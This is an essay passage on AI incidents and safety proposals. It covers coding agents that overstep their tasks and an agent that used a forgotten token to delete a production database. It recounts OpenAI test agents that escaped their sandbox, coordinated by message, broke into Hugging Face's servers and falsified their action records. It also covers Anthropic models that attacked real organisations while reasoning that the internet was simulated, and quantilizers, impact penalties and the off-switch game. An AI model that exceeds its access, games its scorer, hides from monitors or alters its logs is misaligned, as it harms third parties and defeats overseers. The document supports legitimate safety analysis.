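*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents in commercial and open-source products did something outside the job they were given. The jobs were harmless, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. In three products that let agents act fairly freely, the rate ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% across products and models. In a fourth, which asks before continuing, it ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The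 products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

People turn off confirmation prompts because they find them annoying. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who did this to speed up their agents, on machines that also stored passwords for production systems. Two of the agents then deleted tables from production databases. Both tables were temporary and the developers had planned to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing. These agents had roughly the same access as PocketOS's agent and ran the same kind of command. Wide access leads to harm only when there is also a mistake.

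### Backups and delay

If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy of its database with another company, it would have lost at most a day of bookings and the hours needed to restore the rest. When Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian fund UniSuper, the fund had backups elsewhere, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* notes. Separate copies also rescued PocketOS, but they belonged to Railway, which keeps them for disasters such as fires and hardware failures. Crane did not know whether they could be used.

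Backups would not have helped Knight, because restoring its records from 9:29 that morning would not have cancelled the trades it had since made with other parties. Knight did try to return to an earlier state by removing the new code, but that made matters worse.

Speed also played a different part in the two accidents. Knight's loss grew with every trade, so a slower router would have lost less, as the last row of the table shows. The PocketOS agent did all its damage with one command, so it would have deleted the database even if it had typed as slowly as a person. A delay between the command and the deletion would have helped. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have saved everything.

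Railway already had such a delay on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but there was no delay when a program sent the same request directly. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the accident, both routes now have the 48-hour delay.

Knight and Railway had each seen a smaller version of the problem. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks went on using test data after the market had opened. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders. Railway's earlier case was the customer affected on 13 April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from failures while little is at stake. The early failures here were easy to recognise, but the companies drew a narrow lesson or none, and corrected the general fault only after a widely reported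 loss.

### Whose fault it was

One reply to both stories is that the people who granted the access are at fault. The SEC charged Knight with breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. At PocketOS, people disagreed about which humans to blame. Crane accused Railway and Cursor. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that Crane was also criticized, and a reader of Tom's Hardware wondered why anyone would let an agent delete volumes.

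*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyzes the case as an insurer might, spreads the responsibility more widely. PocketOS reportedly had instructions against touching production, but no technical barrier enforced them. The agent could reach a powerful token, and Railway's system allowed one command to delete both the data and the backups.

The reply is largely correct. If the people who granted the access were at fault, the size of the loss depended on choices they made before anything went wrong. This supports the claim that harm grows with how much a system can change, but not the idea that the system must also be intelligent or skilled at pursuing a wrong goal. Knight's router had almost no intelligence and lost $460 million, while one of the most capable models of its time disrupted a small company for a weekend. Knight had far more to lose, and two accidents cannot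 establish a trend, but they show that access and speed are enough to make a small mistake very expensive.

The results of Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that did harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target. Across their reconstructions, differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2%. But all five models were fairly capable, so we can't infer from the 2% how a much weaker or much stronger model would behave. Older and weaker models repeated 23 incidents that all five had avoided, which suggests that greater capability prevents some of these mistakes.

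But the reply holds only if people know what access they have granted, and Crane did not. He never gave the agent the token, but had left it in a file for another purpose, without knowing what it could do. A simple script that met the same credential mismatch would have stopped with an error message. The agent was capable enough to look for another way in, recognise the token and write a command that worked. It thereby gained more access than it had been given, which Knight's router never did.

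Capability and access are therefore harder to separate in an agent than in an order router. A person who uses a more capable agent in effect grants it every forgotten key it can find, so permission rules have to cover all of those keys. Covering them is still ordinary engineering, and Railway did part of it within a week, but it gets harder as agents get better at searching. The developers who turned off confirmations to save time also had a reason to skip this work.

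## Exploiting a score in a weak and a strong system: a 2016 boat race and the 2026 break-ins

In 2016 an OpenAI agent abandoned a boat race to collect points, harming no one. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers while trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats both as reward hacking and reprints the picture of the boat. Unlike Knight's router, which had no score to raise, these agents all pursued a score that differed from what OpenAI wanted. The 2026 agents were far more capable than the boat agent, so comparing the two cases tests more directly whether harm grows with power, although much besides capability changed in ten years.

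### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a test of a reinforcement learning agent in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

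Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat collects 1,000 points on its way to the finish, while circling the lagoon earns 30 points every ten seconds. A boat that circles for 400 seconds gets 1,200 points without finishing the race.

The targets were a *shaping reward*, a series of small payments on the way to a goal that make the goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that such payments can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, this means that each payment has the form

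Φ(new position) − Φ(old position),

where Φ might be the distance covered along the course. The boat then gains points for moving forward and loses them for moving back, so a full circle earns exactly zero. The flaw in CoastRunners was therefore one that a designer could remove with a better formula, once somebody had seen the boat circling.

OpenAI said the behaviour was "harmless and amusing" in a video game. The agent could only steer a boat in a simulated marina, so the worst it could do was lose the race. A researcher could also spot the problem by watching the screen. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

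### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving secret data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it ran this one with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

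Many of the agents could not do the tasks they were given. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the weakness it named could not be used for an attack. ExploitGym's developers had included these tasks by mistake.

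OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

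According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without carrying out the intended attack. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, had instead described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

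OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack did nothing for their scores. They misunderstood the proxy, but several wrote that the attack was outside their task, so they had a fair idea of the intended goal. An engineer who inspected OpenAI's scoring program in advance would have found that it accepted a flag however the agent got it, which was a real flaw. But nothing in the program would have suggested an attack on Hugging Face, because the program lacked the check that worried the agents.

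### Damage, detection and response

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

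Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, reported it to law enforcement, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

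OpenAI could have acted sooner, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists as the main finding of the company's technical report. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt the service and closed the route it knew about, but those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. Like Knight and Railway before it, OpenAI had fixed a specific fault without addressing the general problem.

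OpenAI also had automated monitors that would probably have worked. It uses them to read many of its models' chains of thought, but did not run them on this test. When it later tried its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI isolated the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when its more capable models use tools in tests or training. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even at the average rate during the incident, agents would exchange about 280 messages and files in that time. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is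 broken. Having that option sharply reduced cheating by two of its models on ImpossibleBench.

METR's account is the more independent of the two, but it has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

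### Whether Anthropic's models knew the targets were real

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of these runs its models broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The models were again looking for a flag, this time on the computers of a fictional company. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

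A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise has misunderstood its situation in the strict sense. In its first account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

In a later assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation and reported a fourth incident. It acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The table gives Anthropic's revised view.

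| Model | What it did | What it took the target for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | A real company that it assumed it was allowed to attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation, according to its reasoning |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems unrelated to the test | A copy of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
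| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but mistakenly treated the attack as authorised, because the company happened to share a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic restarted the model partway through its runs and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like a real misunderstanding, though a reckless one, because the model hardly ever checked its assumption.

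Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic made the evidence in the transcript clearer, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that the internet wasn't real was probably not the main cause of its behaviour, since that belief could weaken this much without changing what the model did.

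The internal model seems to be the best example of a model correcting its own misunderstanding. But when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

False information therefore contributed to the three incidents Anthropic examined closely, but it does not fully explain them. Anthropic now attributes them to recklessness and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the models continue the task. In the terms used for the robot nanny, the models were missing a fact that Anthropic should have given them, and their training had not made them careful enough about looking for it.

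### The UK institute's comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools during a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it had designed the test. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, one that reaches its victims through software they rely on.

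AISI then compared models in a simulation, where such an attack could not hurt anyone. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September, found that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

Astra is the more capable attacker. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test against real software and hardware, while Sol solved 14%. This could complicate the comparison, because a more skilled model can carry an attack further even if it is no more likely to start one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each attempt an attack in 20 runs out of 100, and that one succeeds half the time and the other always. A count of completed attacks would make the second look twice as likely to attack. The difference between skill and the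 tendency to attack may not matter much to the person whose software is attacked, but it does matter for deciding whether more capable models are also more likely to go out of bounds.

Other tests suggest that they are not. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket, a security company, complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent results. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the results may differ only because the two tests put the models in different situations.

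A broader AISI study also found that cheating in hacking tests did not rise steadily with capability. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and was either outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models cheated. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

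### How much of the difference is capability

The boat race and the Hugging Face case differ in several ways besides capability, so the comparison alone doesn't show that harm from reward hacking grows with capability.

| | Boat race, 2016 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Win a race | Attack a program |
| Score | Targets hit | Flag retrieved |
| Access | The controls of one boat | Computers with an unintended route to the internet |
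| Agents involved | 1 | About 1,200 |
| Effect of the exploit on the score | 20% above human players | None |
| Harm to others | None | Stolen credentials and exposed data |

The harm depends partly on the task. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to break into computers, and an agent that goes too far in a hacking test commits a break-in rather than hitting another boat, as it might in a race. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has asked them to attack anything.

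Access also explains much of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its models got into the three organisations with basic techniques. But OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out, using previously unknown flaws, so their access came partly from their capability. The same was true of the PocketOS agent, which found a forgotten token. The boat agent had learned only how to steer, so it would have kept circling even if OpenAI had connected its computer to the internet.

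The agents also differed in how they were trained. The boat agent learned its trick by training on the score it exploited. The 2026 agents were not being trained on their ExploitGym score, since ExploitGym was a test, and had learned the habit in earlier training. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. This probably explains why the research model did most of the damage, since GPT-5.6 Sol was of comparable scale and took the same test.

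The instructions and software around a model can affect its behavior more than the choice of model. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the company's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models still claimed to believe they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so the lower rate may not carry over to a real network.

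Capability therefore seems to affect how bad an exploit can be more than how often one happens. No agent in 2016 could have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its instructions. Most of the 2026 agents did not, though they were capable of it. The 1,200 that made contact were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, and some of them read the messages and refused to take part. The rest could do more together than separately because they divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

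The harm was still far smaller than in the theoretical argument. Credentials can be replaced and servers rebuilt, although private data cannot be made private again once it has been public. The agents showed weak forms of two behaviors that Bostrom expected of a superintelligence. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. These agents were trying to fool a scorer, though anyone investigating the attack would have read the same falsified records. METR's and OpenAI's accounts do not describe any attempt to prevent people from shutting the agents down.

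## Quantilizers and other proposals for limiting the damage of a wrong objective

Narrow permissions and backups limit the damage from a wrong objective without changing how an AI system decides what to do. Researchers have also tried to change how it decides, so that it does less harm even if nobody has noticed the error. A *quantilizer* limits how hard the system searches. An *impact penalty* lowers the system's reward for changing what it could achieve, which discourages it from acquiring more access. The *off-switch game* describes a system that has a reason to wait for a person because it is unsure of its objective, however fast it could act alone.

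### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An ordinary optimizer looks for the most profitable strategy, even if it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a *trusted distribution*, such as the strategies human traders use, each weighted by how likely a trader is to choose it.

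Write D(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, and pick a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by their score on the stated objective.
2. It goes down the list from the top until the trusted probabilities add up to q.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, choosing each with probability D(a)/q.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of what traders do. If traders use one of those strategies 0.2% of the time, the quantilizer uses it 20% of the time. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it turns into an ordinary optimizer, restricted to things a trader might conceivably do.

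The guarantee follows from the last step. Let c(a) be the harm an action does that the objective fails to measure, where c(a) is never negative. The quantilizer picks action a with some probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. This limit holds without anyone knowing c, and it is the same however intelligent the system is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple.

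The earlier example of the power grid's coding agent shows how this limit works. The agent had a million plans, about half of which fixed bugs, while one loosened the safety thresholds and scored highest. Suppose the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability. With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the 10,000 top-scoring plans, so it loosens the thresholds one time in 10,000. The other plans all fix bugs, as long as the agent settles ties fairly. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does this by dividing the remaining probability among the tied plans in proportion to D. The average value to the company is almost exactly 0.70, the value of a bug fix. With q = 0.000001, the agent can pick only the disastrous plan.

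The company would do better still with q = 0.5. Half the plans are good, so a more selective agent would gain nothing, and the risk falls to one in 500,000. A small q helps only when good actions are rarer. The next table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that one trusted action in a million is disastrous.

| q | Average score (standard deviations above the trusted average) | Highest possible risk in one decision | Risk of at least one disaster in 10,000 such decisions |
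|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | No protection | No protection |

Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01, or from 0.01 to 0.001, multiplies the maximum risk by ten and adds less than one standard deviation to the score. The risk reaches this maximum only if all the disastrous actions score well enough to be in the top group, though Goodhart's Curse is a reason to expect that some of them will.

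### Many decisions in a row

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of the method. A risk of one in 10,000 sounds small, but the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions at that level is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A program that made decisions as fast as Knight's router made trades would make 10,000 decisions in under seven seconds. Quantilizing limits how hard a system searches, but a fast enough system can use up that protection before anyone checks what it is doing.

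The risk can grow faster if a disaster takes several steps that are harmless on their own. With q = 0.01, each step may be up to 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of three may be up to a million times as likely. If the grid company's engineers would loosen a threshold, silence an alarm and alter the simulator in sequence once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that chose each step separately might do it once in a thousand. Choosing the whole sequence in a single draw would limit the factor to 100, but the designers would then need a trusted distribution over complete plans, and they will have far fewer examples of those.

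### Where a trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer inherits the faults of the distribution it starts from. If one trader in a hundred does something ruinous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from, and the obvious answer is records of people doing the task.

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulations. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its stated objective rewarded it for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward, but its objective rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the objective was the score, which the player could raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the designers did not want this. Agents that maximized the stated objective exploited it in all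 three simulations. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations did better at the intended tasks.

Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines. A lack of data may partly explain the weaker results, since Carey had 380 recorded pinball games and the top 1% of those is about four.

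Carey also worked out when a quantilizer is theoretically the right choice. He divides an action's true value into the stated reward and a hidden part. The quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the hidden part can be very bad but never good. Hidden benefits can mask hidden harm in the trusted distribution. Suppose 99 engineers in 100 each bring a hidden benefit of 1, and the hundredth brings a hidden loss of 99. The average is zero, so the engineers look harmless as a group, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may always copy the hundredth. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

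In *when to use quantilization*, a post on the same results, Carey suggests that the case with no limits in either direction fits a fully general, autonomous system. He thinks quantilizers might suit narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have put everything important into either the objective or the demonstrations. He is unsure whether any important task meets these conditions.

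Quantilizers are least suited to tasks that people cannot yet do. If one research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some cancer, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. At that setting, it offers no protection against any disaster that would occur at least once in a billion trusted plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, predicts that limits on the amount of optimization will generally be too restrictive, because they constrain all of an agent's planning, good and bad alike. It describes a more selective limit, in which developers train a system only on the short-term results of its actions, so that it has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes that would benefit it later. According to the report, combining this limit with approval of the agent's steps prevented multi-step reward hacking in an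 experiment.

### Quantilizing a language model

For a language model, the natural trusted distribution is the model before its developers optimized it against a reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions that this reference model, like the reward, is imperfect.

Developers already use the original model in the KL penalty, but that penalty limits the average divergence from the model, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become. In the earlier example of rare, enormous errors, a policy with a divergence of only 0.003 nats produced one kind of answer 100 trillion times as often as the original model did. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may diverge by as much as 4.6 nats, yet it can produce that answer at most 100 times as often. It therefore protects against an error that the KL penalty misses, even though it changes the model's typical answers much more.

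A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling approximates one without training. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the model writes, so its probability can rise at most n-fold, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Recent research on best-of-n is therefore the closest thing to a test of quantilizers on modern models.

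*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same rise and fall in true reward as Gao and colleagues, and proposes stopping at the peak. To find the peak, developers need some samples of the true reward, though a more expensive model can act as the judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids the need for such samples by penalizing answers that are unusual for the model, on the reasoning that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those.

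*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a method in which a robot's control model generates 75 candidate actions and the robot chooses among several high-scoring ones instead of always taking the top one. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely, and the better settings added about 8 to 9 percentage points. The setting that spread the choice most widely lost most of that gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

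### Charging for impact

An impact penalty needs no record of what people would do. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a version called *attainable utility preservation*. An action with large effects usually changes how well a system could achieve many different goals. A robot that breaks a factory machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, probably including the one its designers should have given it. The designers therefore add a set of auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random, and penalize any action that changes how well the robot could achieve them.

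Write Qᵢ(a) for the value the robot could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ for doing nothing. If R(a) is the ordinary reward, the robot maximizes

R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(∅).

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the illustration below, it is 1 and there are three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Reward | Achievable values afterwards | Reward minus penalty |
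|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Walk around the machine | 0.8 | 9, 9, 9 | 0.70 |
| Push through and break the machine | 1 | 8, 8, 1 | 0.57 |
| Take over the factory next door | 5 | 100, 100, 100 | −4 |

The robot walks around the machine, although nobody told it that machines matter. It also leaves the other factory alone, because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Bostrom's paperclip maker gathers resources because they help with almost any goal, and gathering them would incur a large penalty for the same reason. The penalty therefore discourages a system from seeking access that nobody gave it. But it can miss harm that leaves the system's abilities unchanged. For example, a program may be able to achieve just as much after publishing a stranger's medical records.

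Designers also have to decide what to compare an action with. If they use the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent natural changes, so a robot would have to keep cutting back a growing tree. If they use a world in which the system never acted, a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have been destroyed in that world. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both incentives.

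They tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 random auxiliary goals. The full version got the best outcome in all five. An ordinary agent wedged a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch, while the full version avoided all three. But the full version had a perfect model of its tiny world and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off switch because it compared effects only one step ahead. With λ above 1, that version also never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and cut off every other option.

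Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the idea to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models acting as overseers, and penalized actions whose scores differed from those of a cautious default. They also adjusted λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one. α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If both α and η are 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate does not exceed the target, provided the default is harmless and the overseers can distinguish it from every other action.

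One of their tests used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by behaving unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The table gives the results for one game.

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
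| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the agent committed about two-fifths fewer violations without losing reward. Sonnet 4.5 also judged what counted as a violation, so the rates depend on its ethical judgments. Results from a test with a deliberately misaligned coding agent were similarly close to the targets.

This version controls frequent, small harms better than it controls the worst case. It becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first harmful action blacks out a region. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for those.

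### Asking before acting

The paperclip maker never doubts its goal, so it resists being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what a robot would do if it wanted whatever a person values but was unsure what that was. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. The person knows whether the plan is good and allows it only if it is.

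Say the robot believes there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

Deferring is worth 2 more than acting, because the person will stop the plan in the cases where it would do harm. In general, writing U for the plan's value to the person, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of

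Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

These are 9 and 2 in the example. Neither can be negative, so a robot that trusts the person's judgment never gains by disabling its off switch.

A robot that reasons this way gives up speed to learn something it may not know. This approach would help the nanny whose employers forgot to mention an allergy, if they were there to see the sandwich. But it works only at a human pace, so it would not have helped with Knight's router.

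The model also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the robot put the chance of the bad outcome at 0.1% instead of 10%, deferring would gain only 0.02, so the robot should go ahead if a delay would lose more than that. Human error also weakens the case for deferring. Suppose the person is equally likely to make the wrong choice whether the plan is good or bad. The robot that is 90% sure of its plan should defer unless the person is wrong more than about 18% of the time. For a robot that is 99% sure, that threshold falls to about 2%.

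Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. The reason to defer could also weaken as a system becomes more capable, because it may learn more about what people want and notice more of their mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, so it calculates the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

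How sure the robot becomes depends partly on what it can learn by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what it can learn this way when people's actions fit more than one goal. A person who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee. If filling the kettle is the only sensible first step towards either, a robot that started out undecided will stay undecided, however rationally the person behaves. The paper analyses a way to overcome this limit, in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, perhaps by taking out the coffee first, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them.

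### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

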